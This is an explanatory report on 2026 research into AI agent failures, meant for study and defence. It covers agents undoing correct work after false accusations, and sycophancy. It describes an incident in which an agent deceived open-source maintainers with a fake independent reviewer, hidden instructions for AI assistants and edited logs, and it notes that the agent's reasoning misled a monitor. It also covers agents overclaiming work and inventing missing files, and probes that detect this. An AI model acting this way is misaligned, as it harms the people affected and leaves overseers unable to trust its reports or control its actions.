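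Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's framework for coding agents. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

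### What a grader of replies would miss

Sonnet 5 damaged the work more often than it accepted the blame. Even if every run in which it accepted the blame was also damaging, the share of runs with damage but no acceptance would be:

12.5% − 3.5% = 9.0%

That is nearly three quarters of its damaging runs. A grader who looked only for replies such as "You're right, that was my fault" would have missed them. The damage figures don't depend on the judge, but the exact share is uncertain because the judge agreed with experts about acceptance in only 85% of the runs they checked.

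Opus 5's trajectories could also look reassuring until the model acted. In 59% of its damaging runs, it cited evidence supporting the work before doing the damage. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and then acted on it, as Qwen-3.5-9B did in 95% of its damaging runs.

Grading replies can also produce false alarms. In 6.4% of its runs, Grok 4.5 accepted the blame but left the work intact, so the main harm was an unnecessary apology.

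The source of the accusation affected how agents responded. When it appeared in the project's background files, agents accepted it and made a destructive change in 39.7% of runs. The framework also affected some models. Grok's damage rate was 27.3% in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in all four frameworks, including OpenAI's own.

Mao and colleagues also conclude that agents protect work they have just finished less well than work they inherit. This holds for the evidence they used, but average damage was about one point lower on newly finished work than on inherited work. Seven of the ten better models damaged newly finished work more, while the four weakest damaged it 11 to 20 points less.

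### Accusations that are true

Simple safeguards made agents much less likely to damage the work. Across two models and four frameworks, agents without a safeguard did so in 41.9% of runs. Telling agents to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to about 13%. A program that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence reduced it to 10.8%.

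But every accusation in CAVE-BENCH is false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have a damage rate of zero. Real complaints are often correct, and the evidence may be on a customer's screen rather than in the agent's files. An agent that demands evidence from its own files might refuse to repair a real fault. Mao and colleagues note that testers could extend the design to justified accusations. Until someone does, the results show that the safeguards prevent harmful changes, but not how many useful changes they would also prevent.

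### Do extra rounds of feedback make sycophancy worse?

Agents often revise their work several times in response to comments. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, argues that these extra rounds increase sycophancy. The experiment asked six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether each of 200 hotel reviews was truthful or deceptive. Half the reviews were fabricated. Besides a test with no follow-up, there were three kinds of extra round:

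- a neutral request to reconsider ("Are you sure?")
- an objection from a user who claimed the opposite of the model's answer
- a request to list reasons for and against the answer before giving a final one

Depending on the model, 4% to 11% of answers changed after the neutral request and 15.5% to 34% after the objection. This fits evidence from chat tests that models often defer to a user's stated opinion.

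The evidence that extra rounds amplify sycophancy is much weaker. Jittham measures amplification by the rise in the share of reviews that a model calls truthful. The paper reports an average rise of 12.8 percentage points after an objection, but the figures for the six models average 11.2.

Neither number measures agreement with the user, because the user argued for "deceptive" whenever the model had said "truthful". GPT-4.1 initially called 92.5% of the reviews truthful. If it had switched to the user's answer every time, that share would have fallen to 7.5%, so a completely sycophantic model would have appeared to become much less sycophantic.

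The accuracy figures also conflict. Jittham reports an average fall of 6.3 points after an objection. But the models abandoned correct answers in 19.4% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 6.1%, which implies a fall of:

19.4 − 6.1 = 13.3 percentage points

Jittham proposes that training on human ratings rewards agreement, so each extra round gives the model another chance to give in. A model may also treat a request to reconsider as a sign that its answer was wrong. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

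The models in the experiment had no tools and never went beyond three rounds. Jittham considers the results a lower bound for real agents, but accepts that some features of those agents could reduce the effect. A coding agent, for example, can sometimes run a test to check whether an objection is right. The study is therefore better evidence about sycophancy in short conversations than about agents.

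### An agent that pressured a stranger

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network. AISI let them use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in ten of which agents took unsanctioned action on the real internet. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

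In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise and tried to get malicious code into it. It presented the code as a bug fix and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay this endorsement by a few minutes so it would not look coordinated.

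This was both manipulation and an attempted cyberattack, because the agent invented an independent review, which maintainers reasonably give weight to. It also wrote hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants, so it targeted AI systems as well as people.

A maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its staff discovered the incident when general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within about an hour, then searched the trajectories for similar behaviour. Nobody had been monitoring the agents' messages in real time. The incident lasted several days, so a monitor designed for the exercise might have caught it earlier.

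### Was it a mistake?

The agent clearly made an error when it chose the project. If that error fully explained the attack, giving the agent correct information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the run with simulated tools.

During a long task, software periodically replaces an agent's earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually responded, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. Even after 16 additions, it still carried out the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained a section with instructions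 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A lack of information is therefore not enough to explain the behaviour. The replays also show that asking an agent about its limits is a poor test of whether it will respect them. Five other models frequently continued the attack in replays where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear for just three of the six models when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

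Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One argument was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

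### Was it the test?

The conditions clearly contributed. The agents had internet access and no filters, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But UK AISI found that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

Models also differed under similar conditions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This suggests that something about Mythos 5 made the attack more likely. AISI's replays began after the attack was under way, which may be one reason more models continued it.

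Anthropic found a similar effect in another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library during a test. In replays, the researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to use. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The model's own recent actions seemed to make it more likely to continue.

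Evaluation awareness makes the replays harder to interpret. A model's claim that its surroundings are simulated was false in the original incident but is true in a replay. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, so this result may not carry over to real use. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because the model recognised the simulation too often.

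The replays suggest that Mythos 5 tends to persist with a plan and interpret evidence as supporting it, especially on difficult tasks with few restrictions. They don't show that it seeks opportunities to deceive people or that it would behave this way in ordinary use. The setting also matters in CAVE-BENCH, where some models damage correct work far more often than others, but changing the framework or adding one rule can greatly alter the rate.

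### Records that separate the explanations

To tell whether a behaviour came from an error, the test conditions or a lasting tendency, an investigator needs the trajectory, the exact model version, the information the model had when it decided, and a saved copy of its working environment. They can then resume the run with one thing changed. If correcting a fact stops the behaviour, the cause was probably an error. If making the task solvable stops it, the test conditions are the more likely cause. A lasting tendency should persist through such changes and appear in unrelated tasks. For CAVE-BENCH, a tester could resume the same run three times, with a false accusation, a justified one and a neutral question.

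An agent's written reasoning is useful but can be misleading. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models had written. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the tool results from the software-library incident one at a time, it classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

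The same reasoning misled a new monitor that Anthropic was testing, which reads agents' reasoning. The monitor missed the software-library incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an agent's actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor should therefore check an agent's reasoning against the tool results instead of assuming that the reasoning describes them accurately.

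The open-source maintainers could see only the accounts, messages and proposed code, not these records. The agent had also edited some of its earlier activity to look harmless.

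## Can an agent's report of its own work be trusted?

Suppose a manager asks an agent to read 40 supplier contracts and list the ones that renew automatically. The agent opens only 25 of them but replies, "I reviewed all 40 contracts and found six that renew automatically." The trajectory records which contracts the agent opened, but the manager sees only the final report and has no reason to check the other 15.

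An agent overclaims when it states in its final report that it did work that its trajectory shows it did not do. Leading models often overclaim in tests, even on tasks they could have completed.

### How overclaiming differs from other false statements

The table uses the contracts to separate overclaiming from three similar failures.

| Failure | Example | Evidence needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
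| Overclaiming | The agent says it read 40 contracts after opening 25 | The trajectory |
| Hallucination | The agent says a contract ends in March when it ends in May | The contract |
| Sycophancy | The agent calls a contract safe because the manager said she liked it | The agent's answer when she gives no opinion |
| Deliberate deception | The agent hides the 15 unread contracts in order to look competent | Something that reveals the agent's aim |

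Overclaiming doesn't depend on whether the result is right. If only six contracts renew automatically, the agent's list is correct, but the agent has still overclaimed in its report. An agent that stops after 25 contracts and says so has not overclaimed, although its work is incomplete.

The boundary between overclaiming and sycophancy is less clear, since most people want to hear that a job is finished. A tester can identify an overclaim just by comparing the report with the record of the agent's work, but to call the report sycophantic, the tester would have to show that the user's wishes influenced it.

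Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, express this comparison as a formula. Someone judges whether the agent completed the task, first from the final report *R* and then from the trajectory *τ*. Each judgement, Φ, is 1 for "completed" and 0 for "not completed". The report misleads when:

Φ(*R*) > Φ(*τ*)

When an agent reports success but its trajectory doesn't show it, Guo and colleagues call this "upward deception", after employees who hide failures from their managers. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test but avoids the word "deception", because a trajectory doesn't reveal what an agent intended. That seems the better choice, since the manager has the same false belief about her contracts whether the agent lied, lost track or never checked.

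### OverclaimBench

The most thorough test so far is OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Each of its five tasks requires an agent to review a set of files and write a one-page brief. The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
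| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a company's infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models in their developers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. The prompts asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, and put no pressure on it to lie. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. The number of runs was therefore:

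12 × 5 × 20 − 3 × 20 = 1,140

A program counted a file as "touched" by an agent if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the results of tool calls made by the agent or its subagents (other agents to which it delegates work). This rule is lenient, because an agent that saw one line of a long file got credit for all of it.

When an agent had missed at least one file, an LLM judge compared its report with the list of files it had touched and classified the report by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or claimed full coverage. Smyth and colleagues call reports in the last two categories "misleading".

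### How often the reports misled

Agents touched every file in only 366 of the 1,140 runs. In the other 774, or 67.9%, they missed at least one. Of those 774 reports, 409 claimed full coverage, 213 were silent about the gap and 152 admitted it. The share that misled was:

(409 + 213) ÷ 774 = 80.4%

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6 Terra worded its report on a release check more carefully, saying it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 honestly reported how many proofs it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread ones in one folder the main gap in its review.

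The table gives each model's results. The last column, calculated from the published counts, includes the runs in which the agent touched every file.

| Model | Runs that missed files | Misleading, of those runs | Misleading, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 65.0% | 39% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 66.7% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 75.5% | 40% |
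| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 75.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 82.5% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 82.7% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 85.0% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 85.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 90.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 94.9% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 96.2% | 75% |

The ranking depends on whether silence about missing files counts against a model. Grok falsely claimed full coverage in only 8 runs, the fewest of any model, but was silent about missing files in 54. Opus 5 was never silent about them, but falsely claimed full coverage in 36 runs.

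A user can't tell which runs were incomplete, so she needs to know how often a report that mentions no gap is reliable. Of the 988 such reports, at most 366 (37%) came from runs that touched every file. Even that figure is generous, because 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. In one report, GPT-5.6 Sol said it had read all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of the lines, and the run still passed the lenient test of touching every file.

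The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had no part in deciding which runs were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues had it label each of the 774 reports eight times, and all eight labels matched for 91.1% of the reports. Most disagreements were over whether the agent had claimed full coverage or not mentioned coverage, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. These results show that the judge is consistent, but they don't show that its labels are correct.

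The rates also come only from long file reviews. Smyth and colleagues made all five tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably lead to overclaiming. An agent asked to do something simple, such as rename a file, will probably report its work accurately far more often. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude.

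### Delegating the work

An agent with too many files to read can divide them among subagents. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT-5.6 models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
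| Runs that missed files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

With subagents, far fewer reviews remained incomplete, and the share of misleading reports across all runs fell by about a third, as the last row shows. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, which is true of the reviews that remained incomplete. A manager deciding whether to tell an agent to delegate would care more about the share across all runs.

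Among the incomplete reviews, the share that falsely claimed full coverage fell from 60.5% without subagents to 50.3% with them, while the share that said nothing about coverage rose. The main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

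### What the false reports concealed

An agent that skips files might still find everything important, in which case the overclaim would do little harm. The planted defects test this. When agents falsely claimed full coverage, they missed 720 of 1,237 defects. When they touched every file, they missed 342 of 1,055. The ratio of the two rates is:

58.2% ÷ 32.4% = 1.8

The discussion in the paper describes this as the risk of missing at least one defect, but the calculation is per defect.

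Whether an agent reported a defect depended on whether it had read the relevant lines, not on whether it overclaimed. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where defects were especially hard to spot. But readers of their reports knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

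### When the tools are broken

The OverclaimBench tasks could all be completed, but Guo and colleagues had earlier given 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as instructed, for example because a file-reading tool returned only error messages. The table shows how often, on average, agents failed to disclose the problem.

| Obstacle | Problem not disclosed |
|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 63% |
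| The file did not contain the answer | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similarly named one | 54% |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 72% |
| The file did not exist online | 61% |

In the last two situations, agents also wrote a fake version of the missing file in 22% and 45% of runs, without any hint that it was fake. Some then analysed the fake file. In one task, an agent's log recorded that it had found no dose for a blood thinner, but the agent then reported a specific dose.

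Guo and colleagues describe GPT-5 as markedly safer on the download tasks. It almost always labeled its invented files as synthetic, and it also did well on the task where the file did not exist. However, when there was no download tool, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of runs, which is about average.

A later experiment found much lower rates. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up single values, such as an account balance, with tools that never returned a usable answer. The model gave a dishonest reply in 14.1% of 688 cases, either presenting a value the tool had not supplied or inventing a reason for refusing, such as a privacy policy.

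How often the model was dishonest depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. It was never dishonest when the tool returned an error, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the tool returned "ok" with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' results, where agents often concealed failures that the tools had clearly reported. The difference is probably because Guo and colleagues' tasks were longer and often required a fixed kind of answer, such as one option from a list. When they removed that requirement, the share of concealed failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models they tested. The instructions built into their agent framework don't explain the difference, because Sethi and colleagues tested the same framework's prompt and still found no dishonesty after reported errors.

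### What developers measure

Developers have begun to run their own tests for overclaiming. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company looks for in coding work.

OpenAI tests new models by resampling internal traffic, a method named in its card for GPT-5.5. It gives the new model coding tasks from its own staff and examines what the model does. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the most common category of misbehaviour occurred in 0.251% of these tasks, and quotes OpenAI as saying that the absolute number remains low.

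If "overclaiming success" was one of the categories compared, its rate was at most about one in 400. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 205 of 300 runs, or 68%. Both figures could be accurate, because most coding tasks don't involve reading hundreds of files, and a developer's monitor may flag a false claim that a feature works but not an unread file. Still, OpenAI's figure gives little reason to trust an agent's report on a large archive it was asked to review.

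Anthropic's results are also hard to compare with OverclaimBench. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* summarises that model's card as showing that the model is more honest than its predecessor, especially in agentic work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. That rating covers overall risk, so a model can receive it and still give 62 misleading reports in 100 file reviews.

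### Checking the trajectory

Someone who has the trajectory can compare it with the report. For the contracts, a short program could list the files the agent opened and the 15 it didn't open. A person or an LLM judge then only has to decide whether the agent disclosed this in its report.

The hard part of this method is establishing what the agent did. Xu and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, 584 final reports on impossible tasks. They told it that the agent could not have completed the task as requested, and its labels matched human ones 96.6% of the time. It did much worse when it had to determine from a trajectory whether the task had succeeded.

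It is also easier to verify that an agent opened a file than that it checked the contents. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on one defective proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in corrected form, as if the file had contained the right version. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The trajectory would show that the model read the file, so a program that counts opened files would not detect the problem.

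The record of an agent's work has to be complete and genuine. Gaps in the logs of real coding sessions led a judge to make unsupported accusations. Agents can also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Reading the activations with MCAIR

Xu and colleagues' MCAIR, published in October 2026, looks for signs of a false report in the model's activations while the agent is still working. It uses a linear probe, like those that researchers have trained to detect sycophancy, but combines activations from several steps:

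- the first step, where the model has just read the task
- the last two or three steps before the report
- the final step, just before the model writes the report

For the middle part, MCAIR takes an average that gives later steps more weight. With three steps, the calculation is:

(1 × oldest + 2 × middle + 3 × newest) ÷ 6

The probe turns this combination into a risk score between 0 and 1. It can also score an unfinished run by treating the current step as the final one. On average, runs that ended in false reports already scored higher while the agent was still working.

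To train and test the probe, Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 runs from three small open-weight models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. In 940 of them, the agent falsely reported success on one of Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks. In another 839, it honestly reported that it had failed. In the remaining 1,431, it completed a new task.

Xu and colleagues report two measures of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reports that really are false, with recall, the share of false reports that the detector flags. For Qwen3-8B, precision was 0.779 and recall 0.831, so F1 was about:

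2 × 0.779 × 0.831 ÷ (0.779 + 0.831) = 0.80

AUC measures ranking here, as it does in tests of membership inference. It is how often a randomly chosen false report gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest one. Unlike F1, it does not depend on the alarm threshold.

MCAIR's F1 was between 0.79 and 0.80 for the three models, and its AUC between 0.91 and 0.93. On average, it beat the best LLM judge by 0.059 on F1 and 0.086 on AUC, even though some of the judges had the full trajectory. It scored a step in under 0.2 milliseconds, while a judge took one to three seconds to assess a run.

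The judges were GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, however, so the comparison doesn't show that MCAIR would beat a leading 2026 model. Nor is it clear how much of the probe's accuracy comes from detecting false reports in particular. All the false reports came from impossible tasks, while most of the honest ones came from tasks the agents could complete. Consider a detector that only recognises impossible tasks and flags every one. Across the whole dataset, it would catch all 940 false reports and wrongly flag the 839 honest admissions of failure:

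F1 = 2 × 940 ÷ (2 × 940 + 839) = 0.69

Its AUC would be about 0.82. MCAIR scored clearly higher, so it must have detected something more, but part of its score may reflect how hopeless the task was.

The probe also depended on having seen similar tasks in training. When Xu and colleagues trained it without any examples of web research, its AUC on web tasks fell to 0.498 for Qwen3-8B, no better than guessing. A few labelled examples raised it to 0.842. Like other probes, it requires access to the activations and must be trained separately for each model.

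### Correcting a report before the user sees it

MCAIR can also intervene. When the risk score exceeds 0.5, it tells the agent to stop and check what evidence it has obtained, which tools failed and whether it has used a substitute source. It does the same before the agent delivers its final report. The table shows the share of false reports on impossible tasks under three system prompts.

| Model and prompt | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
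|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, told to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |

Xu and colleagues found that correction reduced the average rate of false reports from 56.9% to 16.3%, a relative reduction of about 71%. They describe this as a 40.6% reduction, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

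The experiment did not include a comparison where every agent got the same request to check its work, whatever its score, so some or most of the improvement might come from the request rather than the probe. Xu and colleagues also tested correction only on impossible tasks. About a quarter of the probe's alarms are false, and a false alarm might lead an agent to doubt good work or report a failure that didn't happen.

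### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader reads only the final report, an agent gets the same reward for claiming to have read 40 contracts as for reading them, and admitting a gap may lower its reward. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete, so whatever they learned from such training did not carry over well to possible but tedious work.

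Training could also have this effect without a careless grader. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, nothing in training would distinguish finishing a task from saying it was finished. The difference would appear only when someone assigned a longer task. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. Doing so would require training models with different rewards and comparing their reports.

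Agents may also overclaim because they lose track of what they have read. This may happen with subagents, whose records the main agent might never see, but it explains many other cases poorly. In OverclaimBench, the largest set of files fit within every commercial model's context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), taking up 76% of the smallest one. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. An agent that has opened only one of 240 proofs has little to lose track of. However, Smyth and colleagues can't rule out context limits as a cause for the open-weight models.

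Agents may also simply be careless. Sethi and colleagues' results fit this explanation well: the model reported failures accurately when the tool flagged them, but often missed those it had to detect itself. Carelessness would also explain why a model corrected a faulty proof without saying so, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and did not check the text. But carelessness alone should also lead agents to report failure after succeeding, and Xu and colleagues saw no case of this.

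That one-sidedness is the best reason to think training plays a part. Carelessness can explain why an agent misses a problem, but a learned preference for answers that look finished would explain why the resulting errors favour success. Pressure from the prompt seems to matter less. Removing the instruction not to give up lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of false reports by only about 7 percentage points and left Gemma's unchanged.

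### What a user can do without the trajectory

The easiest step is to give the agent an explicit way to report failure. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, and when the model gave a status, it was correct in at least 99.7% of cases. They tested this on single lookups, so it may work less well for a long review, where an agent can read some files and fail to read others.

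A general request for honesty helps less. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problems, the rate of concealed failures fell by more than half for two of them and from 83% to 50% for the third. These reductions are larger than the word "limited" in the paper's abstract suggests, but nobody should rely on an agent that still hides half its failures. Users who need answers in a fixed format should at least include an option such as "could not read the file".

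For a long task, the manager could ask for a table with one row per contract and an exact quotation of the renewal clause, then compare a few rows with the originals. Suppose the agent never opened 15 of the 40 contracts and invented their rows. If she picks five contracts at random, the chance that the agent had read all five is:

(25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 8%

She would therefore find at least one invented quotation about 92% of the time. If the agent had skipped only one contract, checking five would reveal the omission 12.5% of the time. Spot checks work well against an agent that skipped much of the work, but they can easily miss a single unread contract.
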